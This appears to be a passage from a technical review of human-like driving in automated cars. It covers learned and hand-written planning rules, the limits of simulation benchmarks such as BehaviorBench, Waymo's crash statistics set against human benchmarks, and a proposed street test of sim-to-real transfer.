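| Average speed | 116.5 km/h | 109.7 km/h |

The comparison is unfair to the network because its inputs included the positions of the surrounding vehicles and the car's own speed, but not the other vehicles' speeds, which the rules depend on. Also, 100 drives without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

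Despite the name, the rules come from Sharifi and Fallah's own knowledge of driving rather than from imitating recorded drivers. For each rule, they created about 1,000 situations and labelled them using that knowledge. The program then found rules that fitted these labels perfectly. Because it mostly recovered what its designers already thought, the study supports the safety of their rules but provides little evidence that the rules are human-like.

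The rules are short enough for a reader to find mistakes in them. Suppose another car cuts in 5 m ahead at the same speed. The lane in front isn't empty, the distance isn't safe and the vehicle ahead isn't slower, so none of the three speed rules applies. The car needs to drop back, but no printed rule makes it do so. A network could have the same fault, and nobody would find it by reading the weights. Still, each rule seems sensible by itself, and finding the gap required comparing all three.

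### Learning rules from recorded drivers

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules from human driving recorded in the nuPlan dataset. The rules only score trajectories that another program proposes, and the car follows the one with the best score.

The researchers started with 83 hand-designed conditions, such as whether the car stays on the road or exceeds the speed limit. Each has a value between −1 (false) and 1 (true). The program learns how to join them with "and", "or" and "not", and whether each must hold all the time or only at some point. It takes the lower of two values for "and", and the higher for "or". If a trajectory scores 0.6 for staying in lane and −0.2 for keeping a safe distance, "in lane and at a safe distance" scores −0.2 and fails, while "in lane or at a safe distance" scores 0.6 and passes.

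Because the recordings contain only good driving, a rule that accepts everything fits them perfectly. Xiong and colleagues avoid learning such rules by gradually tightening the thresholds during training and favouring "and" over "or". When they switched off either measure, all the rules they learned were useless because they accepted everything.

The final system has 124 rules. The number that apply depends on the type of situation, from 13 for stopping to 31 for turning. One rule allows the car to exceed the speed limit only when overtaking. Another requires a comfortable ride whenever the time to collision is safe, which leaves the car free to brake hard in an emergency.

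With 15 candidate trajectories from the rule-based planner PDM, the learned rules scored 0.94 on the Val14 scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 0.93 for PDM's hand-written scoring and 0.81 for a neural network. In reactive traffic, the scores were 0.93, 0.92 and 0.83 respectively. The learned rules led the hand-written scoring by more when the candidates came from other planners. With a simpler planner and replayed traffic, for example, they scored 0.89 against 0.83. In these tests the system was given the other vehicles' movements over the next four seconds, which a car on the road can only predict.

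Learning therefore improved slightly on the experts' scoring and kept the result readable. People still have to design the conditions, since the program can only combine them.

The speeding rule shows why readability matters. Xiong and colleagues present it as a sensible exception, and it may accurately describe what people do, but most traffic laws don't let drivers exceed the limit to overtake. An engineer who reads the rule can delete it, but if a network had learned the same habit, the engineer would first have to notice it in the car's behaviour.

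### Tesla's 300,000 lines of code

Tesla's move to a single network looks like strong practical support for the argument against rules. The network replaced so much hand-written code that a reader could easily conclude that driving needs hundreds of thousands of rules and that Tesla gave up writing them.

A count of lines of code doesn't show how many rules the old software contained, because one rule can take hundreds of lines and much of a planner's code does geometry, optimisation or bookkeeping. The figure comes from Tesla's release notes and covers only the software for city streets. Tesla hasn't published the old code, so outsiders can't count the rules. It also hasn't published a comparison of the two systems with everything else unchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether replacing the rules made the cars safer. At most, the change is evidence that one company found its hand-written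 system harder to improve than a network.

The change also affects how Tesla can correct a fault. When regulators objected to rolling stops in 2022, Tesla could list the exact conditions for the behaviour and disable it. A network trained on videos of human drivers could learn the same behaviour without any list of conditions. Tesla would have to change the training data or add a separate check, then retest the car to see if the behaviour had gone.

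Waymo already uses a separate check of this kind. If the check is readable, an investigator can find out why it blocked a trajectory, but not why the network proposed that trajectory.

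## Whether human-likeness in simulation carries over to real roads

Most of the evidence that a planner drives like a person comes from simulators. A researcher who concludes that the same planner will fit in among real drivers is assuming four things:

1. The simulated road users respond to the car as people would.
2. The simulated scenes are a fair sample of what the car will meet.
3. The measure of human-likeness captures what other people on the road respond to.
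4. The car perceives its surroundings as well as the simulator assumes.

If any one of these is badly wrong, a good score in simulation says little about the road.

### How each assumption can fail

According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA mostly either replay recorded vehicles or control vehicles with simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which leave out much of the variation between drivers.

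Some real drivers are tired, drunk or distracted. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests*, add such drivers to the CARLA simulator using a system called HDSim. A language model describes a driving style and then writes code that distorts what the simulated driver perceives, and an ordinary driving model acts on those distorted perceptions. For example, an aggressive driver sees the vehicles ahead as further away than they are, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved.

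HDSim's simulated traffic exposed up to 68% more failures in the tested systems than standard traffic did, so standard traffic can hide faults. This doesn't establish that HDSim's drivers are realistic, because a simulator in which every driver tried to ram the tested car would expose even more failures. Li, Wu and colleagues also report that the failures resemble real accidents, which is better evidence of realism.

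Clips in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are too short to test how a policy behaves after two minutes behind a delivery van. And because the dataset's designers chose busy scenes, a collision rate per clip can't be converted into a rate per mile. Some simulators also leave out parts of driving, such as the 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, which has no traffic lights or stop signs.

Because the Waymo realism score pools speeds over time, it is barely affected by when a car slows down. An oncoming driver trying to work out whether the car will wait probably pays close attention to that timing.

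Measures of distance have the opposite problem, because they count differences that nobody on the road could notice. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the policy trained with human data was on average 5.6 m ahead of or behind the recorded driver, compared with 13.3 m for self-play alone. The smaller error suggests a more human pace, but other drivers respond only to the car they see and can't know where the recorded driver would have been.

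**Perception.** Most self-play policies receive the exact position of everything nearby. Suppose a policy leaves 1 m beside a parked van, as a person might, but the car's perception places the van 40 cm too far into the road. The car will leave 1.4 m, and an oncoming driver will see it 40 cm further over the centre line than it needs to be. The driving no longer looks human, even though the policy is doing what it did in the simulator.

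### What a replayed driver can't show

Suppose that the automated car edges out from behind the parked van to see whether the oncoming driver will give way, and that 70% of real drivers would slow down and 30% would keep going. A tester has 100 recordings of this street, but in all of them the recording car waited behind the van, so every oncoming driver kept going.

Under log replay, all 100 oncoming drivers keep going when the tested car edges out, and the tester counts 100 conflicts. If the oncoming cars instead follow a rule to brake whenever something blocks their path, all 100 slow down and the tester counts none. Real drivers would have produced 30 conflicts. More recordings of the same kind won't bring the tester closer to 30, because none of the recorded drivers met a car edging out.

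A policy that always waits has no conflicts in either test, so it looks safer than the other policy under replay and equally safe with the braking rule. Neither test shows that it passed up 70 chances to go.

Recordings in which the car did edge out would help only a little, because the other drivers were reacting to the recorded car's timing and position. If the tested car edges out a second later, the replayed driver still slows down at the original moment, for no visible reason.

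Waymo makes the same objection to replay, saying the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". A reactive traffic model trained on data from many drivers might get close to the 70%, but the only way to check its result is to find out what real drivers do.

### One planner in eight kinds of traffic

A tester who doesn't know how real drivers would respond can still find out how much their response matters by keeping the planner the same and changing the traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues designed the BehaviorBench benchmark to do this. It has 2,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset, 1,000 of them busy and 1,000 chosen at random. They chose the busy scenes with a formula whose inputs include how many other road users' paths cross the car's own and how long the time to collision stays below 3 s.

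Four of the eight kinds of traffic are IDM vehicles, replayed vehicles, copies of a self-play policy, and vehicles controlled by the imitation model SMART. For the other four, Distelzweig and colleagues trained another self-play policy that takes its reward weights as an input, as GIGAFLOW does. They set the weights to produce aggressive, normal or cautious drivers, or a mixture of all three.

A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its destination. Otherwise, half of its score depends on driving parallel to the lane, 30% on staying near the centre and 20% on comfort. The table gives average scores out of 100. PDM is the rule-based planner that compares 15 candidate trajectories.

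| Traffic | PDM, busy | Self-play, busy | SMART, busy | PDM, random | Self-play, random | SMART, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 29 | 59 | 34 | 67 | 65 | 48 |
| IDM | 24 | 45 | 28 | 64 | 58 | 48 |
| SMART | 30 | 47 | 37 | 61 | 57 | 47 |
| Replay | 21 | 37 | 38 | 57 | 53 | 50 |
| Aggressive | 21 | 46 | 24 | 55 | 58 | 42 |
| Normal | 14 | 43 | 19 | 54 | 55 | 39 |
| Cautious | 8 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 52 | 33 |
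| Mixture | 13 | 43 | 15 | 52 | 55 | 37 |

In the random scenes, PDM beats the self-play planner in the first four kinds of traffic and loses to it in the other four. A researcher who tested planners only in IDM traffic, as many do, would choose PDM, while one who tested them in the mixture would choose the self-play planner. Some of these gaps are only a point or two, but the gap of nearly six points in IDM traffic is much larger than the variation between training runs.

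Which planner scores higher also depends on the choice of scenes. In IDM traffic, PDM beats self-play by 6 points in the random scenes but trails it by 21 in the busy ones. If a road's traffic were a mix of the two sets, self-play would score higher overall when more than about 22% of the scenes were busy.

PDM and SMART do worst among cautious drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that cars that keep yielding can block the way for a planner that doesn't negotiate. They write that the self-play planner scored best of the three in every kind of traffic in the busy scenes, but their table shows SMART slightly ahead among replayed vehicles. That lead is smaller than the variation in the self-play planner's scores between training runs.

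A self-play policy trained with a simple reward for up to 100 billion steps caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve with more training.

The benchmark also gives a realism score for most of the traffic. In the busy scenes, SMART scored 0.74, the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers 0.68 to 0.69, IDM 0.67 and the plain self-play copies 0.64. The recorded drives scored 0.80. The self-play planner therefore got its best result, 59, in the traffic with the lowest realism score, which is a good reason to distrust high scores from tests where a policy drives among copies of itself.

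BehaviorBench can show that a planner's result depends on the simulated traffic, but not which version of that traffic is closest to a real street. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in every version, and cars disappear when they reach their destinations. The score also doesn't measure human-likeness, since a planner could earn full marks with timing that no person would use.

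### How close the main studies came to a road

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their self-play policies among copies of the same policy, replayed road users and IDM traffic. A policy trained with 30 minutes of human data collided in 0.2% of drives among copies and 2.0% among replayed road users. The figures for SMART, which was trained on the full dataset, were 6.1% and 4.4%. The researchers treat all three kinds of traffic as stand-ins for people and call transfer to real roads "an open question".

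There is also some doubt about whether all their data shows human driving. They trained the policy to imitate the car that made the recordings, and they describe that car as human-driven. Alhuraish and colleagues, who compared how closely drivers cut in ahead of different cars, used the same dataset but treated the recording car as automated. The two descriptions can't both be right for every scene. If software was driving in some scenes, the policy partly learned to drive like an earlier automated car.

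The Driver's Risk Field reproduced trends from earlier studies of drivers, some of them on real roads, but it never drove a car in traffic.

Kolekar's later test-track experiment came closest to running the same planner in simulation and in a real car. The attempt failed before any other road user was involved, because the car couldn't follow the planned trajectories. In simulators, cars often follow their planned trajectories almost perfectly.

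For *DRIFT*, a risk field that carries risk along with the traffic, Wang and colleagues searched recordings of real traffic for moments when a lorry up to 90 m ahead might hide other vehicles. But their near-collision results come from synthetic scenes, so the recordings don't provide evidence that a car using DRIFT would avoid collisions.

Waymo has results from both simulation and the road, but they concern safety rather than human-likeness, and the two sets measure different outcomes. In simulation, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver involved with Waymo's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

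In the real rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much larger when its car was the one behind. So both in simulation and on real roads, the improvement is larger for crashes that the automated car would have caused. The sizes of the improvements aren't comparable, because the simulations covered fatal crashes in one Arizona city, while the real data covered rear-end crashes in four large cities.

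### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its latest comparison with human drivers, released in September, Waymo (2026) counts every crash in which someone reports an injury, whoever was at fault. It finds about 180 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected from its human benchmark. There were about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected.

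The human benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the benchmark's injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

This last adjustment favours Waymo, but it is too small to explain the result. The benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the adjustment it would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and its rate for those is also 82% lower than the benchmark.

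The IIHS comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each crash to pick out those that a person would have reported to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes |
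|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | – |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Most of the difference between a 65% reduction in Los Angeles and a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark.

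San Francisco is also where the two studies disagree most, apart from Austin, where IIHS had little data. Some disagreement is expected because they count different crashes over different periods. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in the IIHS study may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. The comparison area may also matter, because IIHS used crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts its cars use, and dense districts generally have more crashes.

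### What critics say about the record

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and drop about a quarter of those. They judged only 22% of the rest to be serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, and they call their method unsustainable as the number of cars grows. Their judgements were subjective, but the errors would have to be very large and nearly all in one direction to produce a 68% difference.

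The record has other limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately. Its cities get little or no snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cars can also ask a person at a remote centre for information in confusing situations, so the record reflects both the software and that help.

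None of this evidence can be extended to other companies. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates.

Streetsblog USA accepts that Waymo is safer than human drivers but calls the human safety bar "way too low". This criticism also counts against using human-likeness as a goal. If ordinary driving kills and injures too many people, matching it or slightly improving on it is not good enough.

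### Failures in unfamiliar situations

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have reached 15 US cities and keep meeting unexpected situations they have no script for. Waymo's recall over stopped school buses and the US road-safety regulator's warning about driverless cars obstructing emergency crews both involve such situations. The National Transportation Safety Board has also opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

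These reports are compatible with a low crash rate. Over 271 million miles, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times. Even if the cars had handled it badly every time, the crash total would hardly change unless someone was hurt.

Waymo argues that its cars now drive so far each week that they regularly meet situations most people rarely see, and that its crash rate would be much higher if they couldn't handle them. This is a good argument about dangers that lead to crashes, but it doesn't apply to a car that stops in front of a fire engine, which delays the crew without showing up in the injury figures.

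The failures also raise the question of how well simulated scenes represent real roads. Waymo tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles, in traffic that reacts to the car, yet its cars still handle some situations on real roads badly. Some of those situations may have been missing from the simulator. Others may have been simulated with officers or bus drivers who behaved more predictably than real ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo doesn't publish the simulated results for the same events.

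### Safe driving and human-like driving

A low crash rate is evidence that an automated car is safe, but not that it drives like a person. A car that waited behind every parked van until the street was empty might have an excellent crash record, even though the drivers behind it would know that no person was driving.

A very low crash rate may be evidence that an automated car does not take risks the way people do. In 2020, IIHS researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes to estimate how many would still happen if automated cars made the same decisions about risk as people. According to Automotive Fleet, they concluded that such cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes, by perceiving better than people and never being incapacitated. To prevent the rest, the cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

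Waymo's injury crashes are down by much more than the third estimated in 2020. That fits better with a car that takes fewer risks than people do than with one that takes the same risks but sees better. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures cover different crashes and the 2020 estimate was a forecast.

Crash records are also a poor measure of how well other drivers understand the car. Other vehicles run into Waymo's cars less often than into human-driven ones, so dangerous misunderstandings are probably not common. But crash records don't include milder misunderstandings, such as those that only make a driver brake or sound the horn.

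### How real drivers respond

Field evidence on how people react to automated cars is more useful here than crash counts. In the cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues compared, drivers typically left the Waymo car about 2 m less room than they left human drivers. Simulated drivers trained only on how people drive around each other would leave an automated car too much room. A planner tuned with those simulated drivers could then have to brake for cut-ins much more often on real roads than in simulation.

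More human-like driving might not change how people treat automated cars. If people leave less room because they recognise the sensors on the roof, they would do so even for a car whose planner drove exactly like a person, at least until the car looked ordinary.

### A test that would measure transfer

Testing whether human-likeness carries over to real roads requires running the same planner in the same kind of encounter, once in simulation and once on a real street. A street with parked vans would suit this test well, because many times a day drivers there have to work out who goes first.

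The researchers would use three cars of the same model with identical sensor housings. The first would run a planner that scored well for human-likeness in simulation. The second would run one that scored badly but had a similar safety record, and a person would drive the third. All three would need someone on board who could take over, so tinted glass or a seat cover would hide from other drivers whether that person was steering.

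Before any car went out, the researchers would simulate the street with several kinds of traffic and publish their predictions of how often oncoming drivers would give way to each car, how long they would take to decide and how hard they would brake. They would then measure the same things on the street.

Suppose oncoming drivers give way to the human-like planner in 60% of simulated encounters but 45% of those on the street. After 50 street encounters, the margin of error on the street figure is about 14 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. After 200, the margin is about 7 points and the gap is clear. A car that met 40 oncoming drivers a day would reach 200 encounters in five days. By comparison, a fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would have to drive about 15 million miles to record ten injury crashes.

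Comparing the planner with the human driver takes more data, because both figures are uncertain. With 200 encounters each, the margin on the difference is about 10 percentage points, and with 800 each it is about 5. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how small the difference must be to count as human-like.

The simulator might rank the three cars correctly but get the percentages wrong. It would still be useful for choosing between planners, but not for predicting how often drivers would give way. If the ranking were wrong, engineers who used the simulator to make their planner more human-like might make the planner less so.

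The researchers could look for the cause of a mismatch by feeding the car's perception errors from the street into the simulator. If the predictions then matched what happened, perception was the likely cause. If they didn't, the researchers could replace the simulated drivers' decisions with those of real drivers and see whether that removed the mismatch. They could also repeat the drives with the sensors hidden to see how much people were reacting to the look of the car.
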